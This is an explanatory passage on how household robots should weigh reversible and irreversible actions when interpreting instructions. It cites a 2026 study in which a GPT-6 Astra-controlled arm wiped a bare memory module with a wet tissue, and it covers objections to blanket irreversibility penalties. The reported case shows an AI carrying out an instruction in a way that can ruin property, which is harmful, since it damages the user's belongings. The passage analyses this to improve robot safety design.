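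A wrong interpretation matters less when its effects can be reversed. If the robot puts the mugs in the wrong cupboard, the user can move them and say so. The ask-or-act rule therefore gives a wrong act a small penalty, and both a literal and a generous reading are tolerable. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), researchers told a real arm controlled by GPT-6 Astra to wipe an object with a wet tissue. The object was a bare computer memory module, which a wet tissue can ruin, although the same movement would not have harmed a plate. Vijay Kumar, an engineering professor quoted in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, argues that safeguards built for chatbots are insufficient once actions have momentum and irreversible effects.

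However, a robot can't simply avoid everything irreversible. Chopping a carrot and cracking an egg are both irreversible, and Shah and colleagues object to general penalties on irreversible change because such penalties also count against effects that people want. Waiting can do permanent damage too, if a pan is about to catch fire. And some actions are reversible only for a while. Someone can take a vitamin tablet out of a snack bowl, but only if they notice it before a child eats it.
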